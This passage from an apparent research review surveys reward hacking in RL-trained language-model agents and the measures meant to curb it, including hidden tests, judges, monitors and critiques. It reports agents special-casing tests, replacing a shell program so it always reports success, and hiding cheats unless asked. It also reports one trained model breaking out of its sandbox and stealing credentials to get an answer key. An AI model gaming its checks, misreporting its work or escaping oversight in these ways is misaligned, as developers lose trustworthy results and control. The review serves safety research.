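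Reward hacking still appeared around training step 270, when the model began to give empty or irrelevant answers such as "Thank you." The step scorer rated these highly because it couldn't detect that no solution would follow. Taking the lowest step score removes the benefit of padding, but an agent can still avoid low scores by doing almost nothing.

Adding answer checks for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average score to 53.3%, though nearly all of the gain came from one 40-question exam. Answer checks can be exploited too. In a run with a different base model and doubled step rewards, training collapsed within five steps once the checker began to accept long, repetitive solutions. Cheng and colleagues tested PURE only on mathematics, so its effect on agents' turns is unknown.

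### Does cheating in training lead to other misbehaviour?

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave models information about possible hacks, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning on synthetic documents, and then trained them on coding tasks where those hacks worked. The models learned to cheat and also misbehaved on unrelated tests. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, this misbehaviour included sabotage, cooperation with malicious users and pretending to be aligned. Three measures helped: preventing the hacks, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable in that setting ("inoculation prompting").

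*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) tried to reproduce the result with open models and found consistent reward hacking but inconsistent wider misalignment. Two runs with Olmo 7B had overall misalignment scores of 12.8% and 10.0%, mostly because of one test of whether the model would frame a colleague. For two of the four models, the synthetic documents raised the score before any reinforcement learning, so reward hacking can't explain all the misalignment.

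Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents and let GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 discover hacks for themselves. GPT-OSS learned to replace the program that runs shell commands with one that always reports success. Both models often cheated on new coding tasks, but their scores on Anthropic's six misalignment tests did not increase.

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, report much more serious effects in a larger model. They trained an Opus-sized model at Anthropic on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key. The checkpoint from before this training never made unauthorised attacks. The trained model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or rewarded way to misbehave, so ordinary alignment tests would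 probably have missed the problem.

These studies differ in model size, environments and prior training, so they don't isolate the cause of the wider misbehaviour. The Anthropic results are still a strong reason to remove hackable tasks, even if the cheating itself seems harmless. Anthropic has renewed its efforts to remove them, but says reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

### Closing the loopholes

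When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agent, cheating fell almost to zero, but performance on the ordinary tasks fell too. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still write code that special-cased them. Giving agents the option to stop and flag a faulty task cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% on tasks with contradictory tests, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

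Even when the tests are hidden, an agent can cheat if it finds the solution elsewhere in the sandbox. Luo and colleagues describe a repair that blocked access to the solution in the version history but left a readable copy of a hidden test elsewhere. The repair seemed to work when the old exploit was replayed, but the agent found the copy in one of seven new attempts. Developers therefore need to run new attempts after a repair. They also need to check that legitimate solutions still pass. Luo and colleagues also cite a system in which one agent searches for exploits and another fixes the checker. It reduced the success rate of attacks on KernelBench, a programming benchmark, from 62% to 0%.

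In Ghosh's experiments, a sentence telling Sonnet 5.5 not to special-case tests cut cheating from 22 of 60 tasks to one. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, a warning lowered the cheating rate, which was above 50%, by only about 6 percentage points. Warnings may also lose their effect if training keeps rewarding the cheat. When Yudelson and Ivanov added a strict prohibition partway through training, hacking fell briefly and then rose again.

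Requiring two judges to agree should help if they have different weaknesses. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, one judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and another on 13%. Both would accept it on at most 13% of problems, or about 8% if their errors were independent. But a policy could still find a string that both accept. Luo and colleagues had a second judge challenge the first one's verdicts, but only to audit finished attempts. Neither study trained a policy against several judges at once, so the benefit in training is uncertain.

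ECHO's critic, which learns alongside the agent, improved task scores, but the experiment didn't measure hacking. Cheng and colleagues recommend retraining the step scorer as the policy changes, but they didn't test this. A single update is unlikely to be enough. After Lyu and colleagues blocked one string by rule, the policy exploited another. Exposure correctly predicted which string it would exploit next in three of four runs.

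Reviewing trajectories can reveal cheating. Cursor found Composer 2.5's workarounds with monitoring agents. Zhong and colleagues tested language-model monitors, which caught 86–89% of cheats on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. Ghosh's judge caught all 55 cheats, compared with 27 for fixed rules, and wrongly flagged 5 of 202 honest passes. But those cheats were simple, and Ghosh's company was testing its own system.

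Human reviewers can check the monitors' verdicts, but the work is slow and reviewers disagree. In a study by Luo and colleagues, two authors labelled 39 attempts and agreed on 31, and the automated judges matched them on all 31. Training against a monitor can teach an agent to hide its intent, so developers should be careful about turning the monitor's verdicts into rewards.

### Auditing critiques and the agents trained on them

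Written critiques are easier to audit than a numeric reward such as 0.2, which gives an auditor much less to check. An auditor can compare a critique with the trajectory and reject it if it praises code that special-cases the tests or attributes a failure to the wrong turn. With self-distillation, the auditor can also see which tokens the critique made less likely.

An agent's own account of its cheating is less dependable. In Ghosh's experiments, agents admitted all 55 cheats when asked for a final report, but Sonnet and Opus never mentioned theirs without being asked. UK AISI found that models didn't consistently admit attempted cheating even when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

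Even when a critique is accurate, the agent may not learn the lesson it states. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested why OpenAI's o3 behaved as it did at several stages of reinforcement learning, before safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other's said the reverse. Late in training, the grader's supposed preference had a much larger effect on whether the model kept a promise to a supervisor than it did early on. A model could therefore behave honestly because it expects a reward for honesty, and stop when that expectation changes.

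The same uncertainty applies to critiques. Suppose a critic writes that the date-parser agent should handle empty input properly instead of special-casing the test, and the agent's next parser does so. The agent may have learned to check its inputs, or only to avoid what this critic flags. Zhang treats critics' judgements as proxies for causal credit unless someone has checked them against interventions or actual continuations. Such a check can show whether the critic attributed the failure to the right turn, but developers also need to test the trained agent on new tasks, with different hidden tests and no sign that the critic is present.
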